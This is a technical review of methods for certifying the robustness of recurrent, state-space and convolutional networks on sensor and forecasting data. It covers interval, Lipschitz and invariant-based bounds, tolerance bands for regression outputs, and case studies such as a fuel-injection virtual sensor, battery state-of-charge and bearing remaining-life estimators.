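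The bounds still lose precision within each step, and the loss can be large. The ranges of a_t and u_t are loose, and the verifier treats the two as independent although they come from the same input. In Xie and Alanwar's ordinarily trained models, interval bounds overstated the sensitivity to very small changes by a factor of 508 to 178,000. But when the input grew by nearly 4,000 words, each model's typical factor changed little, to between 0.69 and 1.06 times its earlier value. Training for certification reduced the factor to about 2 or less.

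Other state-space models, such as LRU and the complex version of S4D, multiply each state by a fixed complex number λ, which rotates it by an angle θ and shrinks it. A box then grows by a factor of |λ|(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) at each step. For a state that keeps 99% of its size per step, a rotation of 0.6° is enough to make the box diverge. Disks avoid this. Xie and Alanwar prove that disks overstate the radius of the reachable set by a factor of at most π/2, about 1.57, at any length. They tested boxes and disks on two trained models with identical weights. Boxes overstated the sensitivity by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ even before any extra text was added, and disks overstated it by a factor of 5,200 to 6,200 at every length.

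The gated cells of LSTMs and GRUs are the hardest case. Their hidden states always lie between −1 and 1, so the interval boxes can't diverge, but they can grow until they carry almost no information. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM with two hidden units and constant gates whose true states stay within a range proportional to ε. For every ε above zero, its interval box eventually widens to at least 0.94, nearly half the possible range, and a smaller ε only delays this.

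Trained gated cells behave similarly. Along a typical document, the difference between two nearby runs shrank, while the interval bounds grew by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.3 per word. When a single word was uncertain, the radius that interval bounds could certify fell to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value within 16 steps, and they certified nothing at 128 steps or more. CROWN's linear bounds still certified at least a tenth of the initial radius at 64 steps on every document tested, but each bound took almost three minutes to compute.

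### A certificate for any number of repetitions

For models like Mamba and minGRU, Xie and Alanwar derived a certificate that takes the same amount of computation regardless of the sequence's length. It covers a block of inputs that repeats any number of times before a final stretch of data. Each input may vary within its own box, and differently in each repetition.

A single unit and a block of one step show how it works. Let the decay lie between 0.88 and 0.92 and the contribution between 0.95 and 1.05. After many steps, the centre of the interval approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and its radius approaches

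(0.02 × 10 + 0.05)/(1 − 0.92) = 3.125.

The decay is uncertain by 0.02 and the contribution by 0.05. Once the state is between 6.9 and 13.1, no permitted input can move it out of that range. A longer block works the same way, with its steps combined into one map. Each layer's limiting boxes serve as the next layer's input boxes. Starting from the last of these boxes, the verifier runs an ordinary interval pass over the final stretch.

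This box is valid only in the limit of infinitely many repetitions. In the example, the state is about 2.7 after three steps from zero, well outside the box. A certificate for every number of repetitions, including none, therefore has to cover the whole path from zero to the limit, which is much harder. With changes of 10⁻⁸ to the numbers that represent each word, the infinite-length version certified 84% to 93.5% of documents for ordinarily trained models, while the version for all lengths certified at most 0.5%.

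Training can close much of this gap, but only if it accounts for long sequences. In Mamba and minGRU, new information enters a unit with a weight roughly proportional to 1 − a. A unit with a = 0.9999 therefore reaches only 5% of its final interval width within 512 steps. If training penalises wide bounds on sequences of 512 steps, it can reduce the penalty by making units slower, without reducing the width they eventually reach. A model trained for robustness on short sensor windows and then run on a continuous stream could have the same problem.

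Xie and Alanwar instead trained models with the all-lengths bound as part of the objective. With the units' memory also capped at about 512 words, the minGRU-type models reached 83.7% accuracy, and 72.2% of documents had a certificate against synonym substitutions that held for every number of repetitions. This worked partly because the models forget. They showed no detectable trace of a document after 4,096 neutral words, which would be a serious drawback in a model meant to track slow wear in a machine. Mamba did worse with the same training, and two of three runs fell below 78% accuracy.

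The certificate requires every recurrent layer to have nonnegative decays that don't depend on the state, and the state must start at zero. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and it covers only inputs that follow the repeating block. A variant covers every sequence made from a given set of words, but in the tests of the specially trained models it worked only for a single repeated word and certified no documents with sets of 8 or 64 words.

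All of these tests used film reviews of up to 512 words, with licence text as the repeated or preceding material, and networks with two layers of width 64. Xie and Alanwar tested no sensor data, but for a machine that repeats a work cycle, the block could be one cycle, with boxes wide enough to cover the variation between cycles.

### Lipschitz bounds

A different approach bounds how strongly a network can amplify any change in its input. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The bound holds for every pair of inputs, so a user computes it once rather than for each window.

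Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute such a constant for simple recurrent networks with the update

h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b).

Their method uses the slope of tanh, which is always between 0 and 1. If the input of a unit changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δφ between 0 and Δv, so Δφ(Δv − Δφ) ≥ 0. The method writes down one such inequality for each unit at each time step and multiplies each by a nonnegative weight. It then looks for weights that make the sum of the inequalities imply

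‖change in output‖² ≤ L² ‖change in input‖².

Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, finds the smallest L that can be proved this way. The matrix represents the changes in all units and time steps jointly, so the method never has to put a box around the state, which avoids wrapping.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested 100 networks that predict the water levels in three simulated tanks from the inflows. They compared the certified bound L with the largest amplification a gradient search could find. The bound was less than 1% higher for one-step sequences and about 30% higher for long sequences of up to 100 steps. On long sequences, ten million random pairs of inputs gave much lower estimates than the search, so random testing would have made the networks look safer than they were.

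This method includes the initial hidden state in the input. L was highest for one-step sequences and levelled off after about ten steps, as the effect of an error in the initial state faded. Methods that treat the initial state as known do not capture this effect. The effect is important in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly restarts a model to plan its next actions.

The computation grows with the length of the sequence, because the matrix has rows for every input and hidden unit at every time step. Each program bounds only the last output, so bounding all the outputs of a 100-step sequence takes 100 programs. The network must also be stable, which Hamelbeck and Schiffer enforced in training by keeping the spectral norm of W_h, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, below 1.

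Even if L is constant, the bound for sensor noise can grow with sequence length, because L multiplies the Euclidean size of the whole input change. Take the recurrence h_t = 0.5h_(t−1) + x_t, starting from a known state. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.155 at any length. If each of 100 inputs is wrong by up to ε, the Euclidean size of the input change can reach 10ε, so the Lipschitz bound on the output error is about 11.5ε. The true error is never more than 2ε. At 10,000 steps, the bound is about 115ε, while the true limit is still 2ε.

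A network can also be designed so that the Lipschitz bound holds automatically. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) does this for stacks of state-space layers with fixed matrices. The user chooses the bound before training, and LipSSM then builds the layers' matrices from trainable parameters so that the bound holds for any parameter values and any sequence length. Multiplying separate bounds for each layer would usually overstate the total, so LipSSM passes a weighting matrix from each layer to the next and bounds the whole stack. The input norm can also give each sensor its own weight, which suits readings in different units. The guarantee assumes that every layer starts from a zero state, and because it uses the Euclidean norm, sensor noise causes the same growth as before.

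No comparable constant seems to be available for the full Mamba architecture, whose matrices depend on the input. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) needs one to prove that a controller is stable, but only outlines how to derive it and leaves the rigorous analysis to future work.

### Inductive invariants

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling by proving an inductive invariant, which is a statement about the state that remains true from one step to the next. Their example is a cell that computes v_t = max(0, v_(t−1) + x_t) from inputs between −3 and 3, starting at zero. They aim to prove that v stays below 16 for five steps.

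The proposed invariant is that the value stored before step t is at most 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1, when the stored value is zero. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. Therefore, v is at most 15 after five steps. To check the invariant, a verifier needs only one copy of the cell, with the time t and the stored value as extra inputs.

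The size of this check doesn't depend on the number of steps. On a small network, Jacoby and colleagues proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours. The search for a suitable invariant involves every time step, but only for one layer at a time, and it was never the slowest part.

On six larger networks that recognise speakers, the method proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness properties, or 67%. These networks had about 220 neurons, with at most eight memory units per recurrent layer. The sequences had 2 to 20 steps and repeated the same input at each step, with noise of up to 0.01. The method left the other 931 cases undecided, and its success rate generally fell as the sequences got longer.

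The bounds grow with sequence length because the invariants are straight lines in t, while the state of a typical network levels off. For v_t = max(0, 0.5v_(t−1) + x_t) with inputs between −1 and 1, the stored value never exceeds 2. But a line that starts at zero must reach 1 after the first step, so it reaches 19 by step 20. A constant bound of 2 would also be an invariant at every length. Jacoby and colleagues' method covers only ReLU networks and a time limit fixed in advance, and they left LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

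### Perturbation bounds for Mamba

In *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (2026), Cao and colleagues proved that bounded inputs lead to bounded outputs in selective state-space models, which compute their coefficients from the input. However, their bound on the effect of a perturbation can grow in proportion to the sequence length. In *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026), Humphries and Midgley found a bound that does not grow in proportion to the length.

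They write the update of one unit as a weighted average,

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + (1 − A_t) c_t, with A_t = exp(−λΔ_t).

Here c_t is the value towards which the current input pulls the state, λ is a fixed rate, and Δ_t is a timescale that the network computes from the input. A perturbation can change both c_t and Δ_t. Suppose c_t stays between −M and M in the perturbed run and changes by at most η, while Δ_t changes by at most a factor of exp(ρ). If both runs start from the same state within ±M, their states never differ by more than

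E = η + 2M(exp(ρ) − 1).

The proof depends on measuring the change in Δ_t as a ratio. A_t then changes by at most (exp(ρ) − 1)(1 − A_t), so a step that barely updates the state adds very little error. The gap after each step is at most A_t times the old gap plus (1 − A_t) times E. This bound is a weighted average of the old gap and E, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds E.

Cao and colleagues measure the change in Δ_t as a difference, so the error added at each step doesn't shrink when Δ_t is small. The total error then grows with sequence length unless Δ_t has a positive lower limit. In one trained model, the lower limit that Humphries and Midgley could certify was about 10⁻²¹, which is far too small to help.

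For a single unit with M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the new bound E is 0.21, and Humphries and Midgley constructed runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 0.10. For small ρ, no bound based on the same three numbers can be smaller than E by more than a factor of about 2.

The bound gets much looser for a whole block of the network. Humphries and Midgley trained two small Mamba models on one day of order-book data, a stream of 43 features that describe the open buy and sell orders for a fund. The first model kept Δ_t within a fixed range, and the second used Mamba's own formula for Δ_t. After 5,000 steps, Humphries and Midgley's bound was about 540 times smaller than a bound of the older kind for the first model and about 20,000 times smaller for the second. But it was still 300,000 to 3 million times larger than the sensitivity that gradient attacks found. For one block, the certificate guarantees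 only that a change of one millionth in the normalised input moves the output by at most about 9.

Most of this looseness comes from covering every possible input with one bound. When Humphries and Midgley computed a bound around a single recorded window, where the timescales are known, it was at most 12.7 times the sensitivity found with attacks. This bound was almost the same whether Δ_t was measured as a ratio or a difference. A local bound must be recalculated for each window, but it is far closer to being useful for monitoring a sensor stream.

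Neither bound covers Mamba-3, a newer version whose states are complex numbers. Disks don't solve this case either, because their guarantee of a factor of at most π/2 holds only if the rotation doesn't depend on the input. Xie and Alanwar list this case as an open problem, along with whether any fixed-size description can track a gated cell over unlimited steps.

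## Networks that estimate battery charge, engine life and other physical quantities

A classifier's certificate proves that one score stays above the others. But many industrial networks return a number instead of a label, such as the charge left in a battery or the hours a bearing will last. Almost any disturbance of the input changes this number a little, so requiring it to stay exactly the same makes no sense. Certifying such a network therefore requires first deciding how much change is acceptable.

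### A virtual sensor for fuel injection

In an early industrial case, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), from Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Bosch, trained a neural network as a virtual sensor. A virtual sensor calculates a quantity from other measurements instead of measuring it directly. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* describes their network, which estimates how much fuel an engine injected during a short interval. Its inputs are a time series from one sensor and a single value from another. It has only 32 hidden neurons because it has to run on an engine controller.

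The perturbation set reflects the noise observed in the real sensors. Readings from the first sensor can be wrong by 1%, and readings from the second by 0.1%. The table gives the mean relative error (the error divided by the true quantity) over 1,000 test examples.

| Training | No noise | Random noise | Attack | Exact worst case | Fast bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% | 50.1% |
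| With random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| Provable | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.8% |

Only the last two columns contain proven results. A complete method computed the exact worst case, which took 15 to 20 minutes for the whole test set. A relaxation gave the fast bound.

Under attack, the standard network's error rises from 6.6% to 43.9%. Random noise of the same size raises it only to 8.8%, because random errors in many readings partly cancel, while an attack moves every reading in the direction that increases the error most. Wong and colleagues accept that the worst case may never occur in an engine, but use it as a specification: a limit on the error that holds for any noise within the allowed range.

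Provable training lowers that limit. For each training example, it computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the network's output over the perturbation set. If the true quantity is y, the squared error can't exceed the larger of (l − y)² and (u − y)², so training minimises that larger value instead of the ordinary squared error. This reduced the attack error to 16.4% and the proved limit to 16.5%, and brought the fast bound within 0.3 percentage points of the exact worst case. However, the error without noise was higher, at 10.8% instead of 6.6%.

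The 16.5% is an average of worst cases, so a single estimate can be much further off. The proved error was 34.5% for the smallest fifth of the injection range and 9.1% for the largest. Some of this difference arises because relative error is divided by the true quantity, which is small in the lowest fifth. For the standard network, the proved relative error falls from 125% in the smallest fifth to 15% in the largest, but multiplying each fifth's relative error by its midpoint gives an absolute error of roughly 0.12 to 0.15 of full scale in all five. An engineer would therefore find this network fragile mainly at small quantities when limiting relative error, but about equally fragile across the range when limiting absolute error.

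Large injections usually matter more, so Wong and colleagues also trained a version of the network to be provably robust only in the upper 40% of the range. The proved error there was 10.7%, compared with 17.8% for the standard network, and the error without noise was about 3% for both. For the smallest injections, the proved error remained above 100%.

### Tolerance bands

A limit on each individual estimate needs a tolerance band, which is the range around a reference value within which the output counts as acceptable. For a recorded input x₀ with lower limit l(x₀) and upper limit u(x₀), the property is

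l(x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x₀) for every x in the perturbation set around x₀.

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes this as a single quantity,

g(x) = max( f(x) − u(x₀), l(x₀) − f(x) ),

and the property holds if g never exceeds zero. Ducoffe applies it to surrogate models, which are networks that replace a slower calculation, and lets inputs vary by 5%. If the network has several outputs, g is the largest value over all of them.

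The tools described earlier can check this property without new mathematics, so the difficult part is choosing the limits. The check needs one upper and one lower bound on the output, whereas checking a classifier with ten labels takes nine comparisons.

The band's centre determines what the certificate measures. A band around f(x₀), the network's own estimate without disturbance, measures only how much noise can move the estimate. A band around the true value y also includes the network's ordinary error. The two are related by

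|f(x) − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − y|.

Suppose a network's estimate of engine life is wrong by 6 flights on a test window, and a verifier proves that noise can move it by at most 3. The estimate under noise is then within 9 flights of the truth. Reporting the two numbers separately lets an engineer see whether to work on accuracy or robustness.

Sometimes the limits come from the physical system and don't depend on the network's own estimate or its accuracy. Tumlin and colleagues used NNV3 on networks that estimate voltages in a standard test model of a power grid with 24 connection points. The property limits the voltage at each point while the power values there vary by between 0.00001 and 0.01.

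In most cases, the people who act on the estimate have to choose the band. Suppose a maintenance crew checks a bearing every 30 hours and replaces it once its estimated remaining life falls to 50 hours or less. A bearing with an estimate of 51 hours stays in service until the next check, so its true remaining life must be at least 30 hours. The estimate can therefore be at most 21 hours too high. If it is 21 hours too low, the crew only replaces the bearing early. At an estimate of 200 hours, even an error of 100 hours would do no immediate harm. The band should therefore be asymmetric and vary with the estimate. Its width depends on the maintenance schedule, so a developer who sees only the training data cannot work it out.

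### Monotonicity

Engineers often also know in which direction an output should move. Remaining useful life (RUL) is the estimated operating time left before a part fails. If a sign of wear such as vibration increases, an RUL estimate should not go up. Let d be a direction in which signs of wear increase and all other inputs stay the same. The property is

f(x + s·d) ≤ f(x) for every s from 0 to δ and every x in the region of interest.

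A weaker version fixes x at a recorded window x₀. The right-hand side is then a known number, so the property is a tolerance band with only an upper limit, and any verifier that handles bands can check it. But this version compares disturbed inputs only with x₀, not with each other. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours at x₀, 60 hours when vibration is 10% higher, and 90 hours when it is 20% higher. The weaker version holds because both estimates are below 100 hours, even though the estimate rises by 30 hours as the wear gets worse.

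To rule this out, a verifier has to compare two inputs that both vary, which requires two linked copies of the network. One of the ACAS Xu variants added to the competition in 2026 has 50 instances that test monotonicity. Ladner and colleagues list it only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format.

Monotonicity is also hard to prove with approximate methods. The two sides of the inequality are equal at s = 0, so even a slightly loose bound there can make the proof fail. Branch and bound avoids this problem for ReLU networks because its bounds eventually become exact.

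Other properties are much easier to prove once a network is proved fully monotonic. If the output never rises when any input rises, its highest value on a box (a fixed range for each input) is at the corner where all inputs are lowest, and its lowest value is at the opposite corner. Running the network on these two corners gives the exact output range, however many inputs there are. Few sensor models are fully monotonic, because raising an input such as speed or load may increase the output in some conditions and decrease it in others.

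Some developers train networks to be monotonic. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (2025) did this for a network that rates the condition of bearings, using the Pronostia dataset, and the constraint made the trend clearer. A verifier still has to check the trained network, because being monotonic on the training data doesn't prove that it is monotonic for other inputs.

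### Battery charge and turbofan life

In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023), Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson of Vanderbilt University applied tolerance bands to two convolutional time-series networks. One estimates a lithium-ion battery's state of charge (the remaining charge as a percentage of capacity). The other estimates the remaining useful life of a turbofan jet engine.

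They extended NNV to pass star sets through these networks for windows of any length. A one-dimensional convolution applies the same filters at every position, so a longer window needs no new weights. With suitable padding, the output has as many time steps as the input. The convolution is an affine map, so star sets pass through it exactly, and only the activations add approximation error. The experiments didn't use variable lengths, because every window had 30 time steps.

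Pal and colleagues tested four noise patterns, with noise in either one channel or all channels and at either the last time step or all 30. Each noisy reading varied independently by a percentage of the mean.

The paper computes two measures over 100 consecutive time steps. Percentage robustness is the share of steps at which the whole reachable range lies inside the tolerance band. Percentage overlap robustness is the average fraction of the reachable range that lies inside the band. In the paper's five-step example, these fractions are 1, 0.75, 0.6, 0.67 and 1, so the overlap measure is 80%. Only two of the five ranges lie completely inside the band, so percentage robustness should be 40%, although the paper prints 60%.

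Only percentage robustness counts certificates. The overlap measure is not a probability, since it doesn't account for how likely each output is. It can even give a looser verifier a higher score. If the band is 0 to 5 and the true reachable range is 4 to 6, the overlap is 50%, but a looser method that returns 2 to 6 would score 75%.

The battery network takes voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current as inputs. Its training data came from a driving cycle at 25 °C, and the test data from one at −10 °C. The band was ±5% around the true state of charge. The table gives percentage robustness, with the overlap measure in brackets where it differs.

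| Noisy readings | 1% noise | 2.5% noise | 5% noise | Average time at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One channel, last step | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| One channel, all steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21 s |
| Five channels, last step | 100% | 0% (74%) | 0% (36%) | 0.9 s |
| Five channels, all steps | 100% | 0% (74%) | 0% (36%) | 92 s |

With one noisy channel, all 100 steps also had a certificate at 10% noise. Pal and colleagues chose that channel at random, so the result doesn't show that the network tolerates noise in each of the other four.

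The reachable range appears to widen steadily with noise, even though the result drops from 100% to 0%. If the range covers the whole band, an overlap of 74% means it is 1.35 times as wide as the band, and an overlap of 36% means it is 2.8 times as wide. The width thus roughly doubles when the noise doubles. At 1% noise, the range would fill a little over half of the band, which fits the result of 100%. By this estimate, the range outgrows the band at about 1.8% noise, or earlier if the network's own error already takes up part of the band. Tests at more noise levels between 1% and 2.5% would have given engineers the threshold they need.

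Adding noise to the 29 earlier steps made no difference to either measure. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last time step has the greatest influence. Since the overlap figures agree to four digits, the final estimate may depend on the last readings alone, which would make sense for a network that already receives averages of voltage and current. If so, the test doesn't show how noise accumulates over a window. But the verifier still had to process all the noisy readings, which took about thirty times as long for one channel, rather than the three times stated in the paper's text.

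The turbofan data come from NASA's C-MAPSS simulator. The network reads 17 channels, and the test used one engine. The band was ±10 around the true remaining useful life (RUL).

| Noisy readings | 1% noise | 2.5% noise | 5% noise | Average time at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One channel, last step | 13% | 13% | 13% | 1.3 s |
| One channel, all steps | 13% (13.3%) | 12% (13.1%) | 8% (12.6%) | 108 s |
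| 17 channels, last step | 13% | 13% | 13% | 11 s |

These noise levels are the ones in the paper's results table. Its text gives 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, so the true levels are uncertain.

The 13% score mostly reflects poor predictions rather than fragility. When noise affects only the last step, both measures are exactly 13%, so the other 87 reachable ranges don't overlap the band at all. The undisturbed estimate always lies within the reachable range, so at those 87 steps it was wrong by more than 10 even without noise. A network with the same estimates but no sensitivity to noise would also have scored 13%. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network follows the true RUL poorly.

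The only sign of fragility is in the second row, where 5 of the 13 certificates disappear as noise increases. A band centred on the network's own estimate would have measured this across all 100 steps. Pal and colleagues define robustness this way, as |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε, but their experiments centre the band on the true value.

They left out the case with noise in all 17 channels at all 30 steps because it took too long. Its star set needs 510 independent weights. They also argue that noise is unlikely to affect every sensor for an extended period. A fluctuating supply voltage could do so, but the channels could then share one weight per time step. That star set would have 30 weights, as many as in the single-channel test they completed.

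Their monotonicity test is weaker than the robustness tests. In the printed formula, δ can depend on the disturbed input x′. For any x′ above x, one can choose δ so small that x′ falls outside the range, so every function satisfies the formula. The check they ran instead looks at change over time. They fitted a straight line to successive bounds on the RUL and took a falling line as a guarantee that the estimate decreases. But a line fitted to the sequence 100, 98, 99, 95 also falls, even though the sequence rises from 98 to 99. Even if the bounds fall at every step, the estimate can rise within them. For example, if the bounds move from 90 and 100 to 89 and 99, the estimate could rise from 90 to 99.

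NNV3 supports windows of variable length. In Tumlin and colleagues' comparison of sixteen tools, it is the only one marked as supporting such time-dependent networks. This matters less if the window length is fixed, because the convolution is then an ordinary layer that many tools accept.

### Fault severity in an elevator

A band can also be too narrow to be useful. *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2024) studied a maintenance system for elevators, using data from a Siemens simulation. For each journey, experts extracted 187 features from the sensor signals. One group of networks classifies the fault as an ageing pulley, a sliding motion or a damaged bearing. A second group estimates the fault's severity from 0 to 1. Each network has two hidden layers and 48 to 192 hidden neurons in total.

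For the severity networks, each input feature could change by up to ε, and the output had to stay within δ = 2ε of the reference value. The tests used ε = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The verifier pyNeVer certified none of the three severity networks at any of these values. It certified all three fault classifiers at 0.001 and two at 0.01, but none at 0.1.

If a network is close to linear within the box, the three severity tests check nearly the same condition. The network's output can move by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes for all 187 features. The band also grows in proportion to ε, so this sum must be less than 2 in all three tests. A network that fails at 0.001 will therefore probably fail at 0.01 too. To pass, the average absolute slope would have to be below about 0.011 per feature, and the researchers give no engineering reason for that value.

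The narrowest band, with a limit of 0.002, is also much smaller than the networks' own errors. Their mean squared errors on test data correspond to typical errors of 0.08 to 0.12, which are 40 to 60 times the limit. An operator who already accepts an error of 0.1 gains little from a proof that noise adds less than 0.002.

Guidotti and colleagues conclude that the severity networks seem less robust than the classifiers, but the two properties are hard to compare. The classifiers' property allows any change in scores that leaves the same label with the highest score, so the scores can change a lot when an input is far from a decision boundary. The severity networks are allowed only the same narrow band for every input. The researchers also write that pyNeVer found an input that violates the property in each case, but they ran its over-approximate algorithm, and such an algorithm's failure to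 prove a property doesn't by itself show that a violation exists.

### The Collins Aerospace bearing estimator

The best-documented industrial case comes from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life (RUL) of mechanical aircraft parts such as bearings. The company submitted three versions, with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, to the verification competition in 2022. Safety-critical aircraft functions need approval from certification authorities, and Collins wanted the verification community to work on a realistic aviation problem (*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, 2022).

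The benchmark has three kinds of properties. The robustness properties disturb a few readings around a recorded window. The monotonicity properties shift inputs by 5% to 20% from a recorded window, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The "if-then" properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. For instance, one might require that readings typical of heavy wear never produce a long remaining life. If-then properties cover a whole operating condition rather than the surroundings of one window, and wider input ranges make them harder to prove.

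Collins wanted these requirements to hold in general, not just around a few recordings. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each general requirement with a set of local ones, one for each point in the test data. They first tried to prove each local property with sound output bounds, then used simulation to search for counterexamples, which can settle cases that the bounds leave open. Certificates at test points don't cover the space between them, so proving the local requirements doesn't prove the general one. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to show that this reduction is adequate and to bound its error.

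Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV3 on all 62 instances of the benchmark in 2026. It proved 10, found violations in 47 and left 5 undecided, taking 0.29 seconds on average.

A violation means that the tool found a counterexample, not just that a proof failed. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran the network on every reported counterexample and required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output broke its limit only when allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers couldn't use the result to overrule another tool's proof.

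A specification counts as violated if even one input in its set breaks it, so the 47 violations don't mean that the network fails on 76% of bearings. The benchmark also contains 41 specifications that its designers wrote with different levels of difficulty, including disturbances of up to 40% in single readings. The published totals don't separate the three kinds of properties, so readers can't tell whether noise moves the estimates too far, the estimates move in the wrong direction, or they leave the expected range.

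To interpret a violation, an engineer has to look at the counterexample. If a worn bearing or a faulty sensor could produce those readings, the network needs more training or the system needs a check on its inputs. If no real machine could produce them, the perturbation set is too large, and the engineer should use a smaller one and explain why. If the network's estimate falls outside the allowed band by one hour, the band might be too strict for the maintenance schedule.

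The benchmark also seems fairly easy for current tools. The MathWorks library whose interval bounds proved nothing on ACAS Xu got the same three totals as NNV3, in 0.65 seconds per instance. When simple bounds are enough, fast proofs are weak evidence of how a tool would perform on larger networks or with noise across a whole window.

### Evidence for certification authorities

The bearing estimator was also the test case for a joint project between Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the partners published their report in April 2023. They concluded that formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software, can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. These are among the certification objectives in EASA's guidance for machine learning. The project also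 used statistical methods to assess data quality, which a robustness proof doesn't address.

Even in this project, maintenance staff use the network's estimates on the ground, and the network has no direct control over an aircraft. The report recommends no particular method or tool and says verification tools need to become more scalable and more widely applicable. EASA's guidance doesn't prescribe tools either, so a company has to justify its choice of verifier as well as its perturbation set and tolerance band.

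EASA had launched a separate research project, MLEAP, in May 2022 to recommend methods and tools that could meet EASA's requirements. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* says that several areas need further research to find efficient and practicable ways of showing that a product meets a rule. The ForMuLA report was an input to one of MLEAP's tasks, but none of MLEAP's three test cases estimates a physical quantity from machine sensors. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists them as speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and maintenance inspection with cameras.

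The required evidence should also depend on how people use the estimate. *Regulatory Pathways to Certifiable CBM Solutions in Aviation* (2025), a review of maintenance based on a part's measured condition, distinguishes assisting with a maintenance task from automating it. An RUL estimate that is too high may do little harm if a mechanic inspects the bearing anyway, but it could leave a failing part in service if it replaces the inspection. The upper limit of the band has to be stricter in that case.

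NASA (2024) published a list of evidence that it considers relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft, along with further suggestions that are preliminary. Paul, Prince and colleagues developed another approach for the US Federal Aviation Administration, based on Overarching Properties, and tested it on a system that lines up aircraft with a runway. Under this approach, a developer has to show that the written requirements describe what the system should do, that the system meets them, and that any additional behaviour is harmless. A tolerance-band certificate supports only the second point, and only for the inputs it covers. The first point includes whether 20 hours is the right limit for a bearing, and evidence for that has to come from failure records and maintenance practice.

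## Forecasting models

A forecasting model takes a window of past values and predicts future ones. The true future values are unknown at the time of the forecast, so a tolerance band around them is no use then. Many models also return a probability distribution for each future step, and many use their own forecasts as inputs for later ones. These properties affect both what a certificate can guarantee and how hard it is to compute.

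### Definitions of a robust forecast

One option is to compare the forecast with the one the model makes from the undisturbed window. Write f_h(x) for the forecast h steps ahead. The forecaster is stable at a recorded window x₀ if

|f_h(x) − f_h(x₀)| ≤ b_h for every x in the perturbation set and every future step h.

The limits b_h can grow with h, since planners usually accept less precision for next week than for tomorrow. The limits form a tolerance band centred on the model's own output, so an operator can check it as soon as the model produces a forecast.

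On historical data, where the true values are known, a developer can instead limit how much the forecast error grows. The two requirements can give different results, because a disturbance may push a wrong forecast towards the truth. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack on a road-traffic forecaster in which altering one input series reduced the forecaster's loss from 0.228 to 0.219.

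For forecasters that return a distribution, *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) proposed limiting the 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions predicted with and without the disturbance. This distance is the average absolute difference between matching quantiles, where a quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. Suppose the predicted demand for a product is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If a disturbance moves the mean to 103, every quantile moves by 3, so the distance is 3. If the standard deviation rises to 15 instead, the distance is 4.0, although the point forecast is still 100.

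Because the distance is an average, a value of 1 still allows the top 1% of the distribution to move up by 100 units, which would matter to a grid operator who plans for the highest likely load. The definition also treats each future step separately, so it doesn't limit changes in how the steps are correlated. If demand on each of seven days has a standard deviation of 10, the weekly total has a standard deviation of 26 if the days are independent and 70 if they move together.

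### When a forecast should change

A forecaster that always returns 100 satisfies all these requirements but is useless. A good forecaster responds more strongly to a new reading when the change is more likely to be real. Suppose the true load moves up or down by a random amount each hour, and the meter adds noise. If the noise and the hourly movements have the same standard deviation, the best forecast moves by 62% of any change in the latest reading. If the noise is ten times as large, it moves by 10%, and with a perfect meter it moves by 100%. A model that responds less than this underreacts to real changes. The limits b_h should therefore reflect what users can tolerate, and a stability certificate means little without the model's accuracy on clean data.

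Yoon and colleagues' definition pairs a change in the input with a matching change in the output, so it can also describe how a forecast should change. For example, it could require a temperature forecast to rise by 2 °C when all past temperatures are raised by 2 °C. Their own example is the arrival of new data. After a model receives Tuesday's reading, its forecast for Friday should stay close to the one it made on Monday. The further Tuesday's reading is from the model's prediction for it, the more the Friday forecast may change.

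*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) criticises adversarial perturbations as mathematical objects without physical meaning. This objection is fair for a box with a single ε, but much less so for a perturbation set built from known sensor faults.

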